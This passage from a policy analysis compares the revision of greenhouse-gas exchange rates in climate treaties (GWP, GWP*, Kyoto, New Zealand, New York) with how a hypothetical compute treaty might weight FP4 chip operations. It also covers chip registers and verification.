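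New Zealand's experience shows how slow a recalculation can be when it needs a political decision. The Climate Change Commission, the country's independent climate adviser, proposed new limits in its *Advice on the fourth emissions budget* (2024), after changes in how the country measured its emissions had made the 2022–2025 limit easier to meet than the government intended. It recommended lowering the limits by 7 million tonnes for 2022–2025 and 1 million tonnes for 2026–2030 (Climate Change Commission, letter, 2025).

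The government was due to respond by the end of 2025. It postponed the decision to 31 December 2027, according to *Government resets 2050 biogenic methane target*, a notice from the country's Resource Management Law Association. By then, the first period will have been over for two years. These corrections came from better measurement, so they are a model for adjusting a limit, not an exchange rate. An automatic formula would avoid the delay in the compute case.

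The climate examples also differ from this case because Kyoto and the European Union gave countries different percentage targets from the start, so recalculating their limits did not break a promise of equality. A and B had agreed to equal limits, and B could reasonably regard a limit of 560,000 for A as a different treaty.

### Publishing two tables

The parties could publish one table of limits for the old weight and another for the new one, with the date on which the second replaces the first. Each party could then check its position against the new limits before they take effect. The European Union did this for its member states' emission limits.

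Using two tables still leaves open which limits go in the second. If both parties get 400,000 units, the result is the same as changing the weight on a common date. If A gets 560,000 and B gets 400,000, the result is the same as recalculating the limits, which is how the European Union filled its second table.

Negotiators could also compromise by adding up the recalculated limits, which total 960,000, and giving each party half, or 480,000. A would have to retire about 8,600 chips, while B could add 100,000 of its own type. This keeps the limits equal and the ratings accurate, and A gives up far less than under an unchanged limit. An equal limit of 525,000 would let A keep all its chips, but B could then add about 156,000. That would loosen a treaty meant to hold down the total, only because the conversion rate was revised.

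The next table compares the results. The last two columns show, to the nearest hundred, how many of A's FP4 chips each party could hold if it owned no other chips.

| Rule | Weight | A's limit | B's limit | FP4 chips allowed to A | FP4 chips allowed to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight kept | 0.25 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 106,700 | 106,700 |
| Common date, same limit | 0.35 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 76,200 | 76,200 |
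| Limits recalculated | 0.35 | 560,000 | 400,000 | 106,700 | 76,200 |
| Two tables, total divided equally | 0.35 | 480,000 | 480,000 | 91,400 | 91,400 |

Both parties could plan for the switch because they would know the numbers in advance. With 480,000 units each, A would schedule its retirements and B would order chips for delivery after the date. Neither would gain much from disputing the weight once both tables were in force, but A would still benefit from a delay. A fixed calendar date would give A less opportunity to seek one than the European Union's approach, which tied its switch to a reporting rule that governments had not yet adopted.

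The European Union could publish its second table in 2013 because the AR4 values had been available since 2007. Negotiators of a compute treaty might have to sign its limits before anybody knows the next weight. The treaty could list limits for several possible weights, such as 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, or include the formula. Negotiators would then have to decide who bears the burden of a revision before they know how large it is, which may make agreement easier. The European tables offer no precedent for setting limits for a range of possible future values.

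### Separate limits instead of an exchange rate

The parties could do without the weight by setting separate limits for FP4 chips and older chips. New evidence about FP4 would then not affect whether either party complied. Effort would stay constant, and equality would no longer depend on the weight if both parties had the same pair of limits.

Those limits are hard to set. If each party may hold 100,000 FP4 chips and 500,000 older ones, neither has to retire anything, but each can add the kind and number of chips the other already has. At the new weight, each could then reach 925,000 units. Limits of 50,000 and 250,000 would prevent this growth, but A would have to give up half its FP4 chips and B half its older ones. They could swap these chips if A were willing to send its best ones to B. Limits that matched each party's present holdings would allow B no FP4 chips.

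Negotiators would still have to compare the two classes, because B has to judge whether an allowance of older chips makes up for a smaller allowance of FP4 chips. But they would make the comparison only once, during the talks, and new research could not automatically reopen it. If both parties had identical limits for each class, they could sign even if they disagreed about the weight.

Separate limits reduce the parties' flexibility. Under the shared limit at the old weight, B could retire 469 older chips and buy 100 FP4 chips in their place. With separate limits, B could not use room in one class for chips in the other. A treaty designed to prevent dangerous training might accept this loss of flexibility more readily than a climate treaty would.

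The Montreal Protocol shows how to combine separate limits with exchange rates. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in one group and halons in another. The listed ozone-depleting potentials range from 0.6 to 1.0 for the CFCs and from 3 to 10 for the halons. Countries calculate a total for each group, so they can trade one CFC for another but cannot use a cut in CFCs to justify more halons. An error in a halon's value therefore doesn't affect the CFC limit. A compute treaty could likewise use weights only among fairly similar chips.

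New Zealand has separate targets for methane and long-lived gases. RMLA gives them as a 14 to 24 percent cut in methane from living sources by 2050, compared with 2017, and net-zero emissions of long-lived gases. The country still needs GWPs to add up the long-lived gases, but a new GWP for methane does not change the percentage cut that the methane target requires.

Some draft AI agreements already set separate limits on different kinds of quantities. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and also set a maximum speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the other at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues limit both the computing speed and the memory of unmonitored clusters. None of these limits depends on a conversion rate between memory and speed.

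Negotiators need a default for number formats that the treaty doesn't mention, such as a 3-bit format that a new chip might support. In the Kigali Amendment, a listed substance without a GWP counts as zero until the parties give it one. This probably does little harm, because the annex does not identify those substances as commercially important. But a new number format could be the main reason for buying a chip. If the invented treaty had given FP4 no weight, A's chips would each have a rating of 2.5 and A could have held 160,000 of them, equivalent to 840,000 units at the later weight. A safer default would count every operation in an unlisted format as a full FP16 operation until the parties agreed on a weight.

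### Reporting holdings by chip type

Every rule that adopts a new weight requires a record of the chips themselves. If A reports only that it holds 375,000 units, B can't tell whether they are 100,000 modern chips or about 469,000 older ones. At the new weight, the first stock would be 525,000 units and the second would still be 375,000. If a report lists the number of each chip model, anyone with the chips' specifications can apply any later weight.

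Countries already do this for greenhouse gases. The UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* says that each year statisticians revise their emissions figures for every year since 1990 to include better methods, new data and changes in international guidelines. They estimate each gas separately before applying its GWP. A compute register could keep the same choice open by recording chip models, their speeds in each format and their memory, with the weighted total in a separate column.

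The register that Scher and colleagues propose contains most of this. Governments would report the location, type and number of AI chips in monitored clusters, along with serial numbers where available and how the chips are connected, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft doesn't require speeds by number format, but inspectors could look them up if the type were more specific than a category such as "NVIDIA GPU". Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, so asking for the model as well would add little.

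Inspectors could check much of the register with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits to data centres to count chips, followed by security cameras to check that none leave. They think governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. A register would still miss undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking about 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Many of the other chips, about 4.5 million, have known or traceable owners, but the gap is large compared with the 600,000 chips in the invented case.

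A government may not want a rival to know exactly which chips it has and where. It could give the full register only to inspectors and publish its totals at several weights. B could then see that A held 375,000 units at 0.25 and 525,000 at 0.35, without learning which data centres had the chips. The totals would still reveal something about A's mix of chips, but B needs that information to judge a proposed revision.

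The case for reporting the underlying quantities is even stronger for a cap on training runs. Inspectors can return to a data centre and examine its chips, but they can't recount the operations of a finished run unless the developer kept records. A total of 10²⁴ FLOP does not show how many operations were in FP4, or whether they were in the forward or the backward pass, which can affect the value of those operations. The developer would have to record operations by format and stage during the run.

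Regulators also need a way to check those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that rules and voluntary arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on developers' own figures, which none of the three has an independent technical means of confirming. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. This could also confirm which number formats the developer used, if the developer had saved the code and the intermediate versions of the model.

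## Does the climate precedent carry over to compute

Governments revised the exchange rates in the climate treaties without abandoning their limits. The argument from precedent is that parties to a compute treaty could revise its rates by similar rules. It has seven premises:

1. Both systems convert unlike things into one unit.
2. The exchange rate reflects something the parties cannot alter.
3. Revisions are small and slow compared with the commitments they affect.
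4. A trusted body assesses the evidence, and the parties decide whether to adopt its numbers.
5. Parties report the underlying quantities, so anybody can recompute the totals.
6. Most targets are percentages of each party's own baseline.
7. The climate arrangement worked.

If one premise fails, negotiators could still borrow the rules that don't depend on it. For example, reporting each gas or chip separately is useful whether targets are percentages or fixed amounts.

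### A common unit

Accountants use the same arithmetic for greenhouse gases and compute. They multiply each quantity by a rate and add the results to get a total in tonnes of CO2-equivalent or in FP16-equivalent operations.

Greenhouse gases mix in one atmosphere, so a tonne of methane from New Zealand and a tonne from Texas add to the same warming. Operations, however, add up in this way only within a single training run. A thousand separate runs of 10²¹ FLOP total 10²⁴ FLOP, but they produce a thousand small models, which may pose little of the risk of one large model. Hardware capacity adds up better, because an owner can connect chips and use them together.

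The link between the unit and the harm is also less certain for compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed below some number of operations, governments would still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the risk.

A defender of the precedent can reply that governments have used CO2-equivalent for decades even though it is an imperfect proxy too. *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* (Cain, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than a quarter of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little overshoot do not reach net-zero CO2-equivalent emissions by 2100.

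The reply is sound, but climate scientists can use a model to calculate how far a CO2-equivalent total departs from the warming it stands for. Nobody has a comparable model for predicting dangerous capabilities from operations. Parties to a compute treaty could copy the arithmetic, but they would know much less about the error in their unit.

### Designing a chip around the weight

Nobody can engineer methane to warm the planet less per kilogram. All countries together slowly change methane's GWP by changing the atmosphere, but a single government that dislikes the value can only emit less methane or argue for another metric.

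Chip designers, by contrast, choose how fast a chip runs in each number format. Suppose a treaty counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation and rates each chip by its highest weighted speed. Suppose also that an FP4 operation actually contributes 0.6 times as much to training as an FP16 operation, the illustrative figure from the Quartet experiments. The table compares four possible designs, with speeds in PFLOP/s.

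| Design | FP16 speed | FP4 speed | Treaty rating | Useful training capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FP4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FP4 twice as fast as FP16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| FP4 four times as fast | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Same FP4 speed, half the FP16 speed | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |

All four chips have the same rating, because extra FP4 speed does not raise the rating until FP4 is more than four times as fast as FP16. A party with a limit of 400,000 units could obtain 960,000 units of useful capacity by buying the third design. The fourth design has the same useful capacity with half the FP16 speed, which would leave room on the chip for other circuits.

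A weight that is too high also distorts design. If the treaty counted an FP4 operation as a full FP16 operation, the third design would be rated 4 but have a useful capacity of only 2.4. Manufacturers would then have a reason to leave out FP4, although it makes training cheaper. An inaccurate GWP can lead governments to cut the wrong gas, but it doesn't change how much warming a kilogram of that gas causes.

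Manufacturers have designed around rules before. NVIDIA, for example, sold a chip in China after slowing its connections to other chips. Existing products can also influence the rules. The 2026 US limit of 21,000 TPP is just above the rating of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, so officials probably had such products in mind when they chose the number. Both cases involve thresholds, so they are only indirect evidence of how manufacturers would respond to a format's weight.

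The best reply is that a designer gains only from an error in the weight. If the treaty used a weight of 0.6, every chip in the table would have a rating equal to its useful capacity. Chips also take years to design, and a manufacturer that sells worldwide might not build one to suit a treaty between two countries.

But a party can also change the correct weight. Between LUQ and Quartet, better training methods raised the implied worth of a 4-bit operation eightfold. A government could pay for such research, keep the results secret and buy chips that it knew the treaty undervalued. A weight that is accurate for training may also be wrong for inference, the running of finished models.

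This premise therefore fails for compute, which matters most for Kyoto's rule of keeping old values until the next commitment period. For gases, the rule mainly protects plans already made, but for chips it would also give each party several years to exploit a known error in the values.

### Drift during a commitment

Methane's 100-year GWP rose by a third over the 17 years from SAR to AR5, or about 1.7 percent a year. At that pace, it would rise about 14 percent over an eight-year commitment period like Kyoto's second. The ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed rose by half between two successive NVIDIA chips. If a conversion rate rose that much every two years, it would rise 14 percent in about eight months.

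GWP revisions also affect only part of a country's total, because most emissions are carbon dioxide, whose GWP is always 1. When AR4 raised methane's value by 19 percent, the combined 2020 limits of the European Union's member states rose by only 2.6 percent. By contrast, in the last section's hypothetical treaty, a 40 percent increase in the FP4 weight raised party A's total by 40 percent.

Shorter commitments would reduce the problem. If new formats continue to take three or four years to spread, a two-year limit would expire before most developers had adopted one. However, governments would have to renegotiate limits far more often than under Kyoto, and each round would give them a chance to leave. They could instead fix a limit for a longer period and agree on a schedule for revising the weights, but this would depart from Kyoto's rule.

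How much error a treaty can tolerate also depends on its purpose. Cain and colleagues cite a study in which using the 100-year GWP raised the cost of climate policy by 3.8 percent compared with an accurate method of trading off gases. They also cite an estimate that warming in scenarios consistent with the Paris goal can differ by up to 0.17°C depending on how governments use the metric to divide cuts among gases. The increase in cost is modest, but the temperature difference is more than a third of the warming that remained before 1.5°C when they wrote. Even a small error could matter for a compute cap meant to prevent a single dangerous training run, because it could let that run go ahead.

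### Who assesses and who decides

The IPCC publishes GWPs, and the treaty parties decide when to use them. Scientists therefore do not have to negotiate, and governments' obligations do not change automatically when the IPCC revises the values.

A compute treaty would start without such a body. Much of the best public evidence on FP4 training comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret, whereas the lifetime of methane is not proprietary. Governments could create a technical body, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and fund it to run its own experiments. It would still be behind any company with better unpublished methods.

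The IPCC's authority does not extend to the choice of metric, and AR6 recommends no particular one, according to Cain and colleagues. The treaty's scientific advisory body began considering alternatives to the 100-year GWP in 2009 and acknowledged its limits for short-lived gases in 2011, according to the UNFCCC. It has never recommended replacing that metric in the main totals. The dispute centres on methane because its value depends so heavily on the metric.

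### Four ways to count methane

The table uses AR5 values for the first three metrics. The last metric, GWP*, applies the GWP to changes in the emission rate.

| Metric | What it compares | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of methane |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year GWP | Forcing summed over 100 years | 28 |
| 20-year GWP | Forcing summed over 20 years | 84 |
| 100-year GTP | Temperature change in year 100 | 4 |
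| GWP* | Warming from a change in the rate of emission | 8 if emissions are steady, 128 for a new source |

The case for the 100-year GWP rests largely on its simplicity. Every tonne of methane has the same value, whoever emits it, and everyone knows that value in advance. A factory or government can therefore decide how much of each gas to cut without running a climate model. The IPCC described this decentralised choice as one of the main uses of a metric.

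Methane's global temperature potential (GTP) is 67 for year 20 but only 4 for year 100, because most of its warming has faded by then. GTP suits a government that wants to limit temperature at a particular date. The IPCC notes that emissions counted as equivalent under GTP have equal temperature effects in that year, and that GTP gives much less weight to short-term fluctuations. Its weakness is that it ignores the warming in every other year.

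The 20-year GWP suits a government that wants to slow warming soon. Cain and colleagues object that it places a high value on methane cuts, even though the supposedly equivalent amount of carbon dioxide would cause much more long-term warming.

GWP* starts from a physical difference between the gases. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so its warming depends on total emissions over time, while methane's depends mostly on the current rate of emission. Cain and colleagues calculate the warming-equivalent emissions for year t as:

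E*(t) = 128 × E(t) − 120 × E(t − 20)

E(t) is methane emissions in that year and E(t − 20) is emissions 20 years earlier. If a country has emitted 1 million tonnes a year throughout, the result is 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the 100-year GWP gives 28 million, 3.5 times as much. For a source that began within the past 20 years, the second term is zero and each tonne of methane counts as 128 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These results match an AR6 finding, quoted by Cain and colleagues, that over 20 years the 100-year GWP overstates the temperature effect of steady methane emissions by a factor of three to four and understates that of a new source by a factor of four to five.

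In model runs, cumulative emissions calculated with GWP* follow the modelled temperature closely, while cumulative methane emissions calculated with GWP keep growing even as the warming from methane declines. This is a strong scientific case for using GWP* to estimate how a planned series of emissions would affect temperature.

GWP* can mislead when it is used to divide effort among countries. Suppose two countries each emit 1 million tonnes of methane a year, but 20 years ago the first emitted 1.2 million and the second 0.6 million. Under the 100-year GWP, each has emissions of 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Under GWP*, the second has 56 million and the first has −16 million, so the first appears to be cooling the planet because it used to emit more.

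Greenpeace (2024) makes this objection in a submission to New Zealand's methane review, arguing that GWP* puts most developing countries at a disadvantage. Cain and colleagues acknowledge the charge of "grandfathering", or giving past polluters a right to keep polluting. They answer that the result depends on the starting year. If the account begins before industrialisation, it also includes the first country's earlier emissions. They present the method as a way to estimate warming and do not advocate any particular net-zero target based on it.

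Compute has a similar conflict between accuracy and simplicity. In the Quartet results, the value of an FP4 operation depended on the formats used in the rest of the run, much as the value of a tonne of methane under GWP* depends on earlier emissions. An accurate measure would therefore need a formula for the whole run, and it is harder to base a cap on that than on a fixed weight for each operation.

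### Whether preferences followed emissions

New Zealand's livestock industry has openly sought a different treatment of methane. Federated Farmers' *Submission on NZs approach to the 2021 international climate change negotiations* asked the government to internationally promote treating short- and long-lived gases separately, while working on alternatives such as GWP*. Beef + Lamb New Zealand's *Global call for split-gas GHG emissions reporting* describes a coalition that wants governments to stop combining all gases in a single 100-year GWP total.

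New Zealand has a separate methane target, which needs no exchange rate with carbon dioxide. The Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025) says the separate target reflects the country's "unique emissions profile" and the different behaviour of the gases.

But setting the size of the methane target raised the comparison with carbon dioxide again. The Ministry for the Environment's *Methane science and target review* explains that the government set up a panel to estimate what cut would cause "no additional warming" beyond the 2017 level. In 2025 the government decided to lower the 2050 target from a 24–47 percent cut to 14–24 percent. The Climate Change Commission had recommended 35–47 percent. The ministry cited the cost to agriculture, which accounts for most of the country's goods exports, and said it had considered the industry's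 views.

Under GWP*, the lower target fits that principle closely. Suppose New Zealand's methane emissions are 10 percent below the 2017 level in 2030, as the law requires, and 14 percent below it in 2050. For every tonne of methane emitted in 2017, the formula gives 128 × 0.86 − 120 × 0.90, or about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, in 2050. The 100-year GWP gives 24. If the 2050 cut were 35 percent instead, the GWP* figure would be −25.

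Critics objected to the principle itself. 1News' *Govt to lower methane reduction target, rules out methane taxes* (2025) reports that the Green Party called the change a "cheap accounting trick". The Spinoff reports that 26 scientists signed an open letter condemning the review, and that one of them warned of a "dangerous precedent". A target of no additional warming accepts the warming that the country's methane was already causing in 2017, and science cannot settle whether the target should accept it.

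The evidence on Brazil, which has large cattle herds, is much thinner. The programme for a 2012 UNFCCC workshop lists a talk by Brazil's speaker on what policy goals imply for common metrics, and one by New Zealand's speaker comparing GWP and GTP. Pinto de Moura's 2013 doctoral thesis, *The Choice of Multi-Emission Metrics and Implications on International Climate Change Negotiations*, uses Brazil as a case to study how choosing GWP or GTP changes the apparent impact of sectors that emit a lot of methane or nitrous oxide. Neither source establishes the Brazilian government's position.

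Cain and colleagues note that Brazil once proposed to the UNFCCC that targets reflect each country's historical contribution to temperature. That would favour countries that industrialised late, whatever their share of methane, so it is weak evidence that Brazil chose a metric to benefit its cattle industry.

New York State made its own task harder by using the 20-year GWP in its 2019 climate law. The law also counted emissions from producing and transporting imported fossil fuels, and this accounting discouraged natural gas. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Picks Side in Battle Between Climate and Cost of Living* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul later contended that the state calculated methane to a higher standard than other states and the rest of the world. In May 2026 the legislature accepted a switch to the 100-year GWP that it had rejected three years earlier, according to *State Budget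 Thrashes Landmark Climate Law* (Ajasa and Garber, 2026). Business groups welcomed the amendments, while a lawyer for environmental groups accused Hochul of "grade inflation".

The same amendments removed the upstream emissions of imported fossil fuels from the total. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the old method with UNFCCC accounting, which is close to the new one. Under the old method, the state emitted 354 million tonnes in 2023, 14.8 percent less than in 1990. Under the UNFCCC method, it emitted 191 million tonnes, 24 percent less than in 1990. The differences reflect both the change of metric and the removal of upstream emissions, so they overstate the effect of the metric alone.

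The state must recalculate its limits because its regulations set the 2030 limit, about 246 million tonnes, under the old method. Emissions measured under the new method would already be 22 percent below that limit. Applying the original 40 percent cut to the 1990 baseline implied by the UNFCCC figures gives a limit of about 151 million tonnes, which the state would still exceed by 40 million.

Livestock groups therefore tended to prefer the metric that gave their own emissions less weight, and New Zealand's government did so in part. New York originally did the opposite, but reversed its choice when compliance looked expensive. A high share of methane does not by itself predict support for GWP*, because a country whose herd is growing would do worse under it. A self-interested party can also be right about the science, as livestock groups are when they say that the 100-year GWP overstates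 the warming from steady herds.

GWP remained the standard metric despite these disputes. Denison, Forster and Smith (2019), in *Guidance on emissions metrics for nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*, found that it was the metric countries used most often to combine gases in their NDCs. The parties allowed other metrics as supplementary information, which may have helped GWP keep its position. In a compute treaty, a party with many FP4 chips would want a low FP4 weight for the same reason that livestock groups want a low count for steady herds. Supplementary totals at several weights would let that party make its case without changing the binding number.

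### Whether states would list their chips

Countries list each gas separately in their inventories, but often not in their targets. Cain and colleagues want countries to state long-lived gases separately in their NDCs, because a target given only as a CO2-equivalent total could lead to different temperatures depending on the mix of gases. A compute limit has the same weakness if parties state their future plans only in weighted units.

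The stronger objection is that a chip register contains military and commercial secrets. A rival could use it to judge a country's ability to train advanced models or to choose targets for sabotage. An inventory of methane from farms and landfills carries much less risk.

States have disclosed very sensitive facilities before, as Baker shows in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under some treaties, the two countries also reported the number and types of weapons that the treaties limited, and each checked the other's reports with satellites and on-site inspections. A register of chip models and numbers would have much the same form as those reports.

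Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. Weaker earlier systems did fail, especially one that focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite such inspections, so governments strengthened them. For compute, recalculating a total from declared chips is therefore easier than detecting undeclared ones, and the total would be misleading if a party had hidden a data centre.

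Baker also thinks states will probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they currently treat AI security as a lower priority. That could change as the risks become more pressing. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so a compute register could start with the largest data centres and expand.

Training runs would be harder to check than chips. A power meter can show that a data centre was busy, but inspectors also need to know the number format to calculate how many operations it performed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification, including security features on chips, devices that intercept data between chips, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They expect that parties could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and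 staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

States could plausibly disclose enough information to apply new weights to a hardware cap, if they cared about AI risks as much as they have about nuclear ones. A training cap would need reliable records of the computation done in each number format, which depend on technology that does not yet exist.

### Percentages and equal ceilings

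When a target is a percentage of a baseline, recalculating the baseline at the new exchange rate cancels much of the effect of the change. Many of the compute limits drafted so far lack this protection. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training threshold for everyone, and the short-lived American allocation gave most countries equal amounts. Rivals may insist on equal limits because each wants assurance that the other cannot gain an advantage.

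Negotiators could choose percentages instead, for instance by freezing each party's capacity at its current level. A party that is behind would have to accept staying behind for the length of the treaty. Kyoto avoided a similar dispute by giving binding targets only to industrialised countries, but a compute treaty could not work if it exempted one of the two leading powers.

Percentage limits would also protect parties less than they do for emissions, because owners replace chips faster than countries change their mix of gases. Suppose an owner has 100,000 of the older chips from the last section, which run at 0.8 PFLOP/s in FP16 and do not support FP4. Its baseline is 80,000 units. If it may not exceed that baseline and replaces all of them with FP4 chips rated at 3.75 units each, it can hold 21,333 new chips. When the FP4 weight rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the new chips count as 112,000 units.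 The baseline stays at 80,000 because the old chips did not support FP4, so the owner is 40 percent over its limit.

Recalculating the baseline works when old and new holdings are similar, which is least likely when a new format is spreading quickly. Recalculating would also make the parties' limits unequal if they had been equal before.

### How well the climate arrangement worked

The arrangement worked well as accounting. Governments replaced the global warming potential values twice without changing the size of any Kyoto target already in force, and most countries could test the effect in advance with existing data.

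New global warming potential values became compulsory six to twelve years after they were published. That delay may be acceptable for methane, whose value has barely changed since AR5. With a similar delay, a compute treaty could still be using a weight set before the format it was meant to count became widespread.

Weak enforcement is a more serious problem with the precedent. The targets for Kyoto's second period became legally binding only on the day the period ended. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. A government that expects little punishment has less reason to fight over an exchange rate, so GWP revisions may have caused little dispute partly because the targets were weakly enforced.

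New York's experience shows what can happen when a court enforces a limit. The state missed a 2024 deadline for regulations to meet its emission limits, environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a judge ordered it to issue the regulations or seek relief from the legislature. The state appealed, and two days before the appeal hearing, lawmakers changed the accounting method, the interim target and the deadline. The case is only a rough guide to a treaty, because the lawmakers acted openly and a single state could rewrite its own law. It suggests, though, that the exchange rate comes under political pressure once a limit has real consequences. Parties to an enforceable compute treaty would face that pressure from the start, and they would have more at stake than New York did.
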